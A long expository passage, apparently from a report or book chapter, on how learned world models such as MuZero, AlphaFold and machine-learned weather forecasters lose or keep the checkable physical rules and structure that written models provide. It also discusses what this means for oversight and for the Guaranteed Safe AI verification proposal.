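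The first term compares the predicted reward with the observed reward, *u*. The second compares the predicted value with *z*, which in a board game is the final result. The third compares the predicted policy with *π*, the share of the search's simulations that went to each move. The last term keeps the network's weights, *θ*, small.

No term in MuZero's training loss compares a hidden state with a board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". They regarded this as an advantage, because the network doesn't have to model details that make no difference to the decision. DeepMind's plain-language account, *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), gives the example that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than predicting the pattern of the raindrops.

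MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. It also beat the best previous learning program on 42 of 57 Atari games. When the researchers raised its search time in Go from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move, it gained more than 1,000 Elo, almost exactly as AlphaZero did with the true rules. In Atari games, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, which the researchers thought might be because the learned model was less accurate.

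AlphaZero was already superhuman at board games with the rules written in, so keeping them meant little or no loss of capability there. DeepMind removed them so that the system could also handle problems that have no written rules.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a theory of models like this one. Planning programs repeatedly update their estimate of how good a state is, using what the model predicts will come next. For a policy *π* and a value function *v*, the update, known as the Bellman update, is:

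$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v\,(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right]$$

This is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, *S′*, averaged over the actions *A* that the policy might choose. The discount *γ* makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates for all of them.

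Suppose a bishop move in chess leads to position X, a knight move leads to position Y, and the value function scores both at 0.7. A model that confuses X with Y produces the same updates as the true rules, so the confusion cannot mislead a planner that uses only this value function. The model would fail if the planner also needed to predict how many pieces would be left and that number differed between X and Y.

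Each additional policy or function therefore rules out some wrong models. Grimm and colleagues prove that, when the rewards are known, the set of value-equivalent models has at most this many dimensions:

$$|S|\,\bigl(|S|\,|A| - mk\bigr)$$

Here |*S*| is the number of states, |*A*| the number of actions, *m* the number of independent policies and *k* the number of independent functions. With ten states and two actions, a model has 180 free transition probabilities. Requiring it to agree with the real environment for two policies and three functions can still leave 140 dimensions undetermined. The bound reaches zero only with ten functions, which leaves only the true model.

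*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains that this freedom is useful because a model can ignore parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task. But the reward defines the task, and people may care about things the reward leaves out. A warehouse robot rewarded only for deliveries could plan well with a model that doesn't represent whether the robot scrapes the shelves. Nobody could then use that model to check whether a plan would damage the shelves.

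### An imagined line of play

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) examined a search tree from Gomoku, a game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. The search first used *h* to encode the real board. It then chose where to place a stone, *g* produced a new hidden state, and *f* produced a policy and a value from that state. The search repeated these steps from state to state, building lines of several moves.

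In one line, the search placed a stone on an occupied point. In another, Black completed five in a row, which should have ended the game, but the search continued until White had five in a row too. This did not change the value, which still favoured Black.

An observer would see no sign of a problem at these points in the tree, only the name of a move, a hidden state, a policy and a value, just as for a legal move. The dynamics function returns another hidden state for any hidden state and action. AlphaZero's rules code would have excluded the occupied point and ended the other line when Black won.

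An observer who knows Gomoku can get around this by replaying the moves on a real board. But that check relies on a written copy of the rules, which MuZero was built to do without. For a robot in a kitchen, there is no rulebook that someone could use to check its plan.

The impossible lines do little harm to MuZero's play. Guei and colleagues extended 500 games past their end and found that the value predictions stayed accurate for about ten further moves. But the lines are less useful as explanations, because MuZero may have based part of its evaluation on positions that cannot occur, whereas every move in a line that Stockfish prints is legal.

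### Where the model's predictions fail

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the learned model on three tasks. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the sum of the rewards the model predicted with the sum the real environment gave.

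The predictions were almost exact over short sequences, but the error grew with the length of the sequence. This happened even when the actions came from the policy that had gathered the training data, and even within the five or ten steps used in training. The model was therefore not value-equivalent, although the researchers had trained it with a value-equivalence objective.

He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its value. They found something similar when they used a model from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later policies. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander the errors were so large that the early model could not have been used to identify a better policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps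 are too few for the rewards to differ much.

MuZero's policy normally steers the search towards actions the agent already favours, whose results the model also predicts best. The researchers removed this guidance, so the search treated all actions alike, and replaced the value estimates at the end of each line of search with random play inside the model. Planning then worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

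This complicates oversight, because someone who asks what would have happened if the system had acted differently is usually asking about an action it was unlikely to take, and the model is least reliable for those actions. Written rules are as exact for a terrible move as for a good one. He et al. warn that their results may not apply to systems with additional training objectives, and DeepMind's results in Go suggest that a learned model of a board game can support much deeper search.

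Two years earlier, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, had found a different problem. In one of their tasks, MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They computed the hidden states for one successful drive both by encoding every real observation with *h* and by encoding only the first observation and using *g* to predict the rest from the car's actions. The two paths should have coincided, but the predicted one ran through a completely different region of the space of hidden states. This divergence appeared in experiment after experiment, and no term in MuZero's loss discourages it.

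The states from real observations preserved much of the car's position and speed, though in a stretched and curved form. A person could therefore learn how the network encodes the present and still misread its plans.

De Vries and colleagues tried two remedies for the drift. One penalizes any gap between the predicted state and the encoded one, and the other trains the network to reconstruct the observation. Neither helped in Cart Pole. In MountainCar both made learning faster, though all versions eventually performed equally well. Agents without a remedy could still solve MountainCar when they saw the real state only once every ten steps, so the drift had not made their plans useless.

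### Turning hidden states back into pictures

Guei and colleagues could recognise the impossible positions in the Gomoku tree partly because they had added a *decoder*, a network that turns a hidden state back into an observation. During training, a new loss term compared the decoder's output with the real board or screen, for the current state and for up to five predicted steps. For the Atari games, they also included a penalty for drift, like the one de Vries and colleagues had tried. For comparison, they trained a second network without the decoder for each game.

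| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 9×9 board (Elo) | 1089 | 1000 |
| Gomoku (Elo) | 1049 | 1000 |
| Breakout (points) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (points) | 4529 | 3733 |
| Pong (points) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The differences are too small and inconsistent to show that the decoder helps or hurts. A lead of 89 Elo corresponds to a score of about 62%, but changing the weights on the two extra loss terms moved the Go rating between 919 and 1131 with no clear trend. The capability penalty was therefore close to zero in these small networks, apart from the computation the decoder needs in training. They had only two or three building blocks, compared with 16 in the original MuZero, and the penalty could be different at full scale.

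In the board games, the pictures showed stones in the right places for the current position and a few moves ahead, but the stones became blurred by about 20 moves ahead. In Ms. Pacman the ghosts were blurred, and in Breakout the ball was sometimes missing.

A Breakout player can hardly score without knowing where the ball is. The agent scored well, so its hidden state presumably contained the ball's position in some form and the decoder failed to draw the ball. A ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error. Someone who relied on the picture would have concluded that the agent had lost track of the ball.

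The decoder also did worse in unfamiliar situations, where an overseer would most want a clear picture. When the researchers gave the final networks positions from the earliest training games, which the agents no longer reached, the reconstructions showed stones where there were none and left out bricks and ghosts. But a blurry reconstruction can serve as a warning. In the Gomoku tree, the decoder reconstructed the legal positions accurately and the impossible ones indistinctly, and Guei and colleagues suggest using reconstructions to look for states that MuZero is unfamiliar with.

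The search works on hidden states and never uses the decoded board, however clear the picture is, so moving a stone in the picture would not change MuZero's move. To make the search depend on the picture, engineers would have to decode each predicted state and encode the picture again before planning the next step. Schrittwieser and colleagues had rejected planning with pixels as too computationally demanding for large problems.

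### World models with and without a decoder

Other families of world model have included decoders from the start, mainly because reconstructing observations helps the network learn. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes a widely used example, DreamerV3, which learns to predict hidden states, rewards and whether an episode will continue, and uses a decoder to reconstruct what the agent observed. The policy then trains on imagined sequences of hidden states, so it doesn't use the decoder's reconstructions either. Oh (2026) writes in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that the decoder serves both learning and interpretation.

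Recent work has looked for ways to learn without image reconstruction. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) removes the image decoder to avoid the computation needed to reconstruct every pixel, and instead adds a small component that maps the hidden state to the encoded image. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) also avoids reconstruction and matches the standard Dreamer on Crafter, a survival game. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two versions without a decoder. One of them, NE-Dreamer, learns to predict how the network will encode the next observation.

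These methods tie the hidden state to observations more closely than MuZero's loss does, so they may reduce the drift that de Vries and colleagues found. But they tie it to an encoded observation, which is another list of numbers. A decoder trained afterwards could recover only the detail that the hidden states had kept.

The effect of a decoder on performance seems to depend on how the world model is used. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a robot policy trained inside a world model improved more on a set of long tasks when the model had a decoder. The same paper notes that another 2026 system, LeWorldModel, planned better without one. It suggests that planning benefits from compact states with little visual detail, while learning a policy benefits from richer ones. If that is right, keeping the decoder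 improves performance in some systems and reduces it in others, and engineers who choose by performance will drop it from the systems that plan.

### Rules written by a language model

Engineers can also restore the rules as code. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers gave a language model a plain-language description of a game and some records of play, and had it write the world model as a Python program. The program's functions compute the next position, list the legal moves and detect the end of the game, the three things AlphaZero's search took from the rules. A conventional tree search then uses the program to choose moves. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) gives the functions plain names such as "get_legal_actions", so a reader can go straight to the part they want to check.

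This restores AlphaZero's hooks for planned moves, provided the program is correct. The 2025 researchers checked theirs by comparing its predictions with what happened in randomly played games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that a program can pass this test and still be inadequate for playing the game well. A particular rule may matter only in situations that random play rarely reaches but a strong player aims for.

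Narrow tests can also miss errors in hand-written rules. No chess player can castle before the fourth move, so the count of five-half-move sequences would be correct even if the castling rule were wrong. But a person who suspects a mistake in castling can find that rule in a program and read it, while MuZero's network contains no written rule to read.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to make an explicit world model part of the safety case for powerful AI systems. They argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence, because testers can miss serious failures and the world changes after the tests. Their proposal combines a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that uses the world model to prove that the system meets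 the specification, or to bound the probability that it doesn't.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification would require it to reject sequences that someone could use to produce a pathogen. The world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the verifier would check that the risk from each requested sequence stays below a set limit. The AI system handling requests could remain a black box, since its outputs would have to pass the verifier, much as proposed actions have to pass the shields in control software.

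Without a world model, a verifier can check only what the system outputs, such as whether a sequence is on a banned list. To check what the output would lead to, it needs a model that describes the world in the terms the specification uses. MuZero's model does not use those terms. To write even a rule as simple as "never put a stone on an occupied point" as a condition on the hidden state, someone would first have to work out which numbers encode an occupied point.

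Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which means no model, to level 5, where no model is needed because the specification has to hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is level 1, and MuZero's model belongs there at best. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects. At level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of physical law. Hand-written models, such as those engineers write for aircraft controllers, rank near the top. Weather equations are also hand-written world models, though forecasters have to approximate them.

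One reason they give for requiring a readable world model, rather than a fully readable system, is that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing chess well. AlphaZero fits this description, since people could read the rules it was given but not its network. They acknowledge that whether world models are also simpler than strategies in other fields is an empirical question.

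The main objection is that the proposal only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this point in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and says he would prefer to spend that effort on working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that engineers have known the practical limits of such proofs for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, calls these two critiques the most substantive.

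AlphaZero never faced this objection, because in a board game the written rules are the world. Elsewhere, Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, and the verifier has proved that a system stays safe for *n* steps according to the model. The probability that it stays safe in reality is then at least:

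$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If *ε* is one in a thousand, this gives 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The calculation shows how quickly a guarantee weakens, but it needs a trustworthy figure for *ε*, and Hatfield-Dodds doubts anyone can supply one.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The gap in this argument is that people may be unable to state safety rules in a model, however accurate it is. MuZero's model of Go is accurate enough to support very deep planning, yet nobody can state a safety rule in it. A dangerous system might depend on a similar model.

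Their best reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that regulators and outside experts can challenge those assumptions when they are written into an explicit model. This is a good argument for having a world model that people can inspect, even if the guarantee turns out to be weak. It doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds's question about whether the effort would be better spent elsewhere.

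It is also uncertain how much work verification would add and how much performance it would sacrifice. Dalrymple and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, because developers could reuse specifications and proof methods for later systems, whereas they have to repeat thorough testing each time. They do not estimate the loss in performance. It could be considerable where people are involved, since they doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They propose that the model allow for a range of things a person might do and that the system be required to be safe for all of them. Such a system will sometimes have to reject plans that would have worked.

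## Physical laws in the model: protein structure and weather forecasting

A program can contain all the rules of Go because people invented them, but it can only approximate the laws that govern molecules and air, which physicists had to discover. Weather forecasters and many of the researchers who predicted protein shapes used to start from equations for those laws. Learned systems now do both jobs at least as well. MuZero's hidden states have no fixed meaning, but these systems predict physical quantities such as the positions of atoms, wind speeds and temperatures. The same laws still apply to those quantities, so people can test a prediction without understanding the network.

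### A chain of rigid pieces

A protein is a chain of small units, called *residues*, that folds into a particular shape. One way to predict the shape is to calculate the forces between the atoms. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that this approach is attractive in theory but has proved very hard even for moderate-sized proteins, because the simulations take too much computation and the models of the forces are not accurate enough. People could read the force equations, but the equations rarely produced the right fold, so biologists lost little when a network replaced them.

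That network, AlphaFold 2, learned from known structures and from the sequences of related proteins. In the 2020 round of CASP, a blind contest to predict unpublished protein structures, its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms (Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

The last stage of AlphaFold 2 kept some hand-written chemistry. For each residue *i*, the network outputs a rotation *R* and a shift *t*, and the program applies them to a fixed template of the residue's backbone atoms. Atom *a* ends up at:

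$$x_{i,a} = R_i\, y_a + t_i$$

Here *y* is the atom's position in the template. The distance between two atoms of the same residue is then:

$$\lVert x_{i,a} - x_{i,b} \rVert = \lVert R_i\,(y_a - y_b) \rVert = \lVert y_a - y_b \rVert$$

The shift cancels out and a rotation doesn't change lengths, so the bonds within this part of the residue are correct whatever numbers the network produces, even before training. For the side chain, the network supplies only *torsion angles*, which set how far each group of atoms twists around a bond. Twisting cannot stretch a bond or turn a residue into its mirror image, so nobody has to test for these errors.

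The joints between residues had no such guarantee, because the two atoms that form a joint belong to different rigid pieces and the network could place them any distance apart. Jumper and colleagues deliberately left the joints free so that the program could adjust every part of the chain at once without moving the rest. The network often broke the chain while it worked. The researchers added a penalty for bad joints late in training, but the joints became exact only in a final step, when the program adjusted the atoms' positions using Amber, a hand-written model of the forces between them. This step removed the violations without making the structures more accurate.

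### Atoms placed by diffusion

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, drugs and other molecules. The frames and torsion angles used in AlphaFold 2 suit amino acids but are awkward for arbitrary chemicals. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) also found that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's last stage reduced its accuracy only slightly. They replaced that stage with *diffusion*. In training, the computer adds random noise to the atom positions in known structures, and the network learns to recover the original positions. To make a prediction, the program starts from random positions and removes the noise over 200 steps.

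With a lot of noise, the network has to learn the overall shape, and with a little noise it has to learn local chemistry. It usually gets bond lengths right because its training data contains so many of them, but no equation in the program enforces them.

Some of the errors that remain concern handedness. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, and a drug may work in only one of them. AlphaFold 3 receives a reference structure with the correct handedness in its input, yet it got the handedness wrong in 4.4% of cases on PoseBusters, a benchmark of 428 proteins with small molecules bound to them. The program made 25 predictions for each case and ranked them by its own confidence, and Abramson and colleagues divided a prediction's score by 100 if it had the wrong handedness or overlapping atoms. The 4.4% is the error rate after this ranking, which cannot repair a prediction and so does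 not help when all 25 are wrong.

AlphaFold 3 also sometimes puts atoms on top of each other. In complexes with several copies of the same protein, entire chains have overlapped. The ranking penalty made this rarer, and nearly all the remaining overlaps were in very large complexes of protein and nucleic acid. In an outside test, *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues, 2026) examined five AlphaFold 3 predictions for each of 66 targets from the 2022 CASP round. For 26% of the targets, all five predictions had at least one basic physical error, such as overlapping atoms, distorted bonds or wrong handedness.

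Parts of many proteins have no fixed shape, and AlphaFold 2 showed them as long, loose ribbons that a biologist could recognise at a glance. A diffusion network like the one in AlphaFold 3 tends to fill these regions with compact, plausible-looking structure, which researchers call hallucination. A check for bad bonds and overlapping atoms would not catch this, because an invented helix can be chemically correct. AlphaFold 3 usually gives these regions very low confidence, but the visual clue can be missing. Abramson and colleagues added predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes, to the training data so that the new network would produce loose ribbons too. This greatly reduced the hallucinations. They also changed the ranking to favour structures with more exposed surface.

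### What physical steering costs

Abramson and colleagues made many predictions and ranked them. The developers of Boltz-1, which *PoseX* (2025) describes as an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, instead tried to influence the predictions as the program made them. Their method, *steering*, uses hand-written formulas whose values rise when a bond is too long, a flat ring bends or two atoms overlap. The program follows several candidates at once, favours those with lower values, and nudges their atoms to lower the values further.

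Steering doesn't change the network's weights, so comparing Boltz-2 with and without it is a fair way to measure the capability penalty. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues ran both versions on five test sets and scored the best of five predictions for each target. The last two columns show how often the program placed the small molecule within 2 Å of its true position.

| Test set | Valid, no steering | Valid, steering | Within 2 Å, no steering | Within 2 Å, steering |
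|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP15 | 69.7% | 100% | 45.3% | 42.5% |
| CASP16 | 53.8% | 100% | 36.3% | 32.2% |
| PoseBusters, single chains | 94.8% | 100% | 68.7% | 64.9% |
| PoseBusters, complexes | 50.0% | 100% | 62.1% | 60.3% |
| Boltz test set | 60.8% | 100% | 61.9% | 62.3% |

Placement got slightly worse on four of the five sets. The researchers attribute the differences to noise, which is reasonable for the CASP sets, where they could score only 12 and 9 targets. But they also describe a case in which steering moved all five predictions to the same clean but wrong position, so there may be a small real loss. Steering also took 1.5 to 2.1 times as long, and nine targets needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte processor has.

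Results from Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, suggest that most of this penalty is avoidable. During the last 40 of the 200 steps, their program measures the distances between atoms, pushes overlapping ones apart and corrects the geometry of small molecules, limiting each correction to 0.45 Å. Every target in all five sets then had a valid prediction. Placement matched that of unsteered Boltz-2, and running times stayed within 3.5% of its running times.

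The timing of the corrections matters. On targets where Boltz-2 had produced at least one invalid prediction, a single correction after the last step gave valid structures only 22% of the time. Repeated corrections at the end raised this to 90% but made the structures less accurate. When the program corrects atoms during sampling, the network can adjust everything around them. The network kept only about 8% of each correction at the next step, but the effect accumulated. Over the 40 steps, the overlap in the network's own proposals fell by 80%, while in uncorrected runs it rose by 12%.

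Other groups have also restored validity with little or no loss of accuracy. *AtomSteer* (2026) raised the share of valid Boltz-2 predictions from 51.0% to 93.4% on 1,103 targets and also improved placement. *Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection* (2025) built the correction into the network's training and reports 100% validity with no loss of Boltz-2's accuracy. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues say this approach gave up accuracy for speed, but they could not compare the two methods directly because the trained model was not public.

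A score of 100% is weaker than AlphaFold 2's guarantee for a single residue. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues acknowledge that their program reached validity in these tests but does not guarantee it. Their definition of validity also covers only the kinds of error that the program corrects, so it leaves out others, such as strain from twisted bonds. Their separate checks on bond geometry and packing found no new damage. *AtomSteer* shows how a standard check on double bonds can stop being informative. Most steering methods pass it more than 99% of the time, but it tests only which side of the bond the attached groups are on, not how far the bond has twisted away from its true angle.

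### What the equations of the atmosphere let people check

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations of motion and heat to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change in each. It uses simplified formulas with tuned constants for processes too small for the boxes, such as cloud formation. The best-known model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its high-resolution forecast is called HRES.

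The equations imply facts that anyone can check in the output. Dry air does not appear or vanish over a ten-day forecast, so its total mass should stay the same:

$$M = \sum_{\text{boxes}} A \left( \frac{p}{g} - W \right)$$

Here *A* is the area of a box on the map, *p* the surface pressure, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *W* the water vapour above each square metre. Surface pressure measures the weight of the air above. Total energy should also change only by the difference between the heat entering and leaving the atmosphere.

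Wind and pressure have to match as well. Away from the equator, the force from differences in pressure nearly cancels the effect of the Earth's rotation, so large-scale winds stay close to the *geostrophic wind*:

$$u = -\frac{1}{f}\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial y} \qquad v = \frac{1}{f}\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}$$

Here *u* is the eastward wind, *v* is the northward wind, *Φ* is the height of a surface of equal pressure multiplied by *g*, and *f* depends on the latitude. If that surface drops by 100 metres over 1,000 kilometres at 45° north, the wind should be about 9.5 metres per second. A forecast with a deep low and only light winds around it is probably wrong. *Hydrostatic balance* similarly relates the temperature of a layer of air to its thickness.

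Forecasters can also change the starting conditions slightly and run the model again. The equations imply that the disturbance should spread at a limited speed and, if it is very small, grow quickly at first. This growth limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather and is why forecasting centres run *ensembles*, sets of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions.

Another advantage of the written model is that it calculates the effects of winds, sunlight and condensation separately, so a meteorologist who sees suspicious warming can find out which of them caused it. No test of the output can replace this check, which takes expertise because the programs are enormous. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, counted 376,578 lines of code in a United States government model and 5,417 in GraphCast, a learned model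 from Google DeepMind. The shorter program is not easier to check, because what GraphCast learned from weather data is in its weights.

### Testing learned forecasters

GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. They predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then use that prediction as the input for the next one. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether their forecasts obey physical laws. It also included HRES and NeuralGCM, Google's partly learned model. It took one ten-day forecast from each model for each day of 2020, calculated the same quantities for each, and used ERA5 as the reference.

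| Measure at ten days | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in dry air (% per day) | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | −0.0001 |
| Drift in water, relative to ERA5 (% per day) | −0.101 | −0.270 | +0.185 | +0.018 |
| Drift in energy, relative to ERA5 (% per day) | −0.010 | −0.018 | −0.002 | +0.003 |
| Excess mismatch of wind and pressure (m/s) | 0.17 | 1.76 | 2.08 | −0.50 |
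| Finest detail kept (km) | 112 | 505 | 1,127 | 315 |

GraphCast's loss of dry air would lower the average surface pressure by about 0.3 hectopascals over ten days, which hardly matters for a forecast. If the loss continued for a year, the model would lose more than 1% of its atmosphere. NeuralGCM's figure for dry air is less impressive than it looks, because Kasteleyn and colleagues calculated it using ERA5's surface pressure. The water figure is better evidence because the humidity came from the model itself.

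HRES didn't conserve everything either. It lost water and energy, and its energy drifted more than GraphCast's. ECMWF tunes HRES to forecast the next several days accurately, not to keep these totals exact.

The difference is clearer in the mismatch between wind and pressure. Real winds are never exactly geostrophic, so the researchers measured how much larger the mismatch was in each forecast than in ERA5. By the tenth day, the excess reached 28.8 metres per second in FuXi, which is missing from the table because its humidity was not available.

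The last row of the table gives the scale below which a forecast has lost more than half of the wind energy in ERA5. For GraphCast, that scale grew from 320 kilometres at the start of the forecast to more than 1,100 at the end. GraphCast learned to blur its forecasts because of the error measure used in training. The usual measure penalises a storm predicted in slightly the wrong place twice, once where the storm should be and once where it shouldn't, so a blurred forecast scores better. Blurring also made one of the physical tests misleading, because the learned forecasts came closer to perfect hydrostatic balance than ERA5 did. An overseer who looked only for the smallest imbalance would have preferred the most blurred forecasts.

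A different training objective can produce the opposite error. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found that most models trained on squared error lost wind energy during a forecast, while FCN3, trained on a score for probability forecasts, gained it.

Tests with small disturbances have had mixed results. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that very small disturbances grow quickly in physical models but not in Pangu-Weather, so its forecasts wrongly implied that weather can be predicted indefinitely far ahead. With disturbances as large as today's measurement errors, it behaved much more like a physical model. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam then gave Pangu-Weather artificial situations unlike its training data. When they changed only the pressure, the winds adjusted to match within about six hours. The network had evidently learned a good deal of physics that nobody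 had written into it, but only experiments could show how much.

### Bounds on what the network can output

ECMWF has run its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), as an operational service since February 2025. Early versions sometimes predicted negative rainfall. They also sometimes predicted more rain from convection, the rising air that produces showers, than rain in total. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, describe how they made both errors impossible by adding a final layer of simple functions:

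$$\text{total} = \max(0,\, a) \qquad \text{convective} = \min(1,\, \max(0,\, b)) \times \text{total}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the network's raw outputs. Total rainfall cannot be negative, and convective rainfall is always a fraction of it. Similar bounds apply to humidity, soil moisture and cloud cover. All these bounds hold for every possible output, as does the rigidity of the pieces in AlphaFold 2.

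These bounds improved the forecasts. To separate their effect from that of other changes, the team retrained the new version without the bound on total rainfall, as they report in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). Without it, the rain forecasts were about as good as the old version's. With the bound, they gained about a day, so a four-day forecast was roughly as good as a three-day one had been.

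The explanation is that without the bound, the network has to output exactly zero wherever no rain falls. Small errors in either direction are penalised, so it tends to predict drizzle. With the bound, any negative number means no rain. When the researchers removed the final layer to look at the raw numbers, they found strongly negative values over the Sahara that rose smoothly towards zero near areas of rain. The network had learned something like a measure of how far a place was from rain, although nobody had explicitly trained it to produce one and it doesn't appear in the published forecast.

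The bounds enforce only the constraints people thought to specify. Moldovan and colleagues did not impose conservation of mass or energy, although they cite another group that added both to FuXi and also reduced false drizzle. The bounds also do not prevent blurring. AIFS predicts too little heavy rain and too few completely clear or overcast skies, but all of these forecasts are within the bounds.

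AIFS still forecasts better than the IFS on most standard scores. In the medium range, it was 12 to 24 hours ahead in skill. ECMWF replaced it with a second version in May 2026. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that the new version blurs less but has slightly larger average errors, which they consider a good trade. The ensemble version of AIFS originally lacked the single forecast's bounds, and ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* warned users that its physical consistency was unlikely to match that of the IFS. ECMWF says the ensemble now has the same bounds.

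### Keeping the equations in the middle

NeuralGCM keeps much more of the old structure. Hand-written equations calculate how air moves and how it carries heat and moisture. A neural network replaces only the simplified formulas for clouds, radiation and other small-scale processes. It takes one vertical column of air at a time as input and outputs how quickly each quantity in that column should change. Kochkov and colleagues made the equations differentiable, so forecast errors can be traced back through them to adjust the network. Training runs the whole model forward for up to five simulated days, compares the result with ERA5, and adjusts the network to work well with the equations.

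This brings back part of the breakdown that fully learned models lack. People can separate the moisture that winds carried into a column from the moisture that the network added or removed. The network gives only the net change, however, so they cannot tell how much of it came from rain and how much from evaporation.

NeuralGCM and GraphCast were the most accurate models that Kochkov and colleagues tested for forecasts of one to three days, and they differed little from each other. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on almost every measure up to 15 days. Its forecasts also differed from one another by about as much as they differed from the real weather, as they should in a good ensemble. NeuralGCM kept wind and pressure closer to their real relation than GraphCast did, though HRES was slightly better than both. When both models were trained on data up to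 2017, GraphCast's errors grew for later years, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend.

So the equations reduce accuracy little, if at all, at these ranges. But they made training take about six times as much computation as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather, according to Kasteleyn and colleagues. NeuralGCM also uses a coarser grid, with points 0.7° apart instead of 0.25°, so it cannot show the smallest features that the other models start with.

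The network can still add the wrong amount of heat or moisture at every step, so the written core does not make the whole model safe. Kochkov and colleagues started 37 simulations of a 40-year period, and only 22 finished without becoming unstable. When they raised the sea surface temperature by 4 °C, the model no longer responded as climate scientists expect. They list adherence to physical constraints among the remaining problems for climate models with learned parts, including their own.

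Kasteleyn and colleagues did not test AIFS, so these results cannot be used to rank all three designs on a single scale. A learned model with bounded outputs seems the best choice for a ten-day forecast, since the bounds improve the rain forecasts and have almost no downside. The case for keeping the equations is much stronger for simulations of years or decades, because small leaks accumulate.

### Laws that outlast the program

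AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 work very differently inside, but a chemist can measure a bond in either one's output in the same way, because the physical laws apply to the molecule whichever program predicted it. The test can also be built into the program, as in the corrections to Boltz, which work somewhat like the runtime checks that engineers put on controllers. Few other uses of AI have such laws, and a summary of a contract, for example, can't be checked against an equation.

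A prediction can pass the test and still be false. For example, a forecast of a calm day can satisfy every conservation law and still miss a hurricane. People have to wait for the weather or do the experiment to find out whether a prediction is right. Physical laws are most useful for rejecting bad predictions early and with little effort.

Some of the checks also depend on the old programs more than they appear to. Adding up the mass of the air requires only the forecast, but Kasteleyn and colleagues judged most properties against ERA5, which ECMWF produced by combining observations with its physical model. The same model supplies the starting conditions for AIFS. In May 2026, when ECMWF improved the model's treatment of snow on sea ice, errors in the new AIFS's Arctic temperatures rose by as much as 30% by one measure, because the network had seen only five months of data from the improved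 model.

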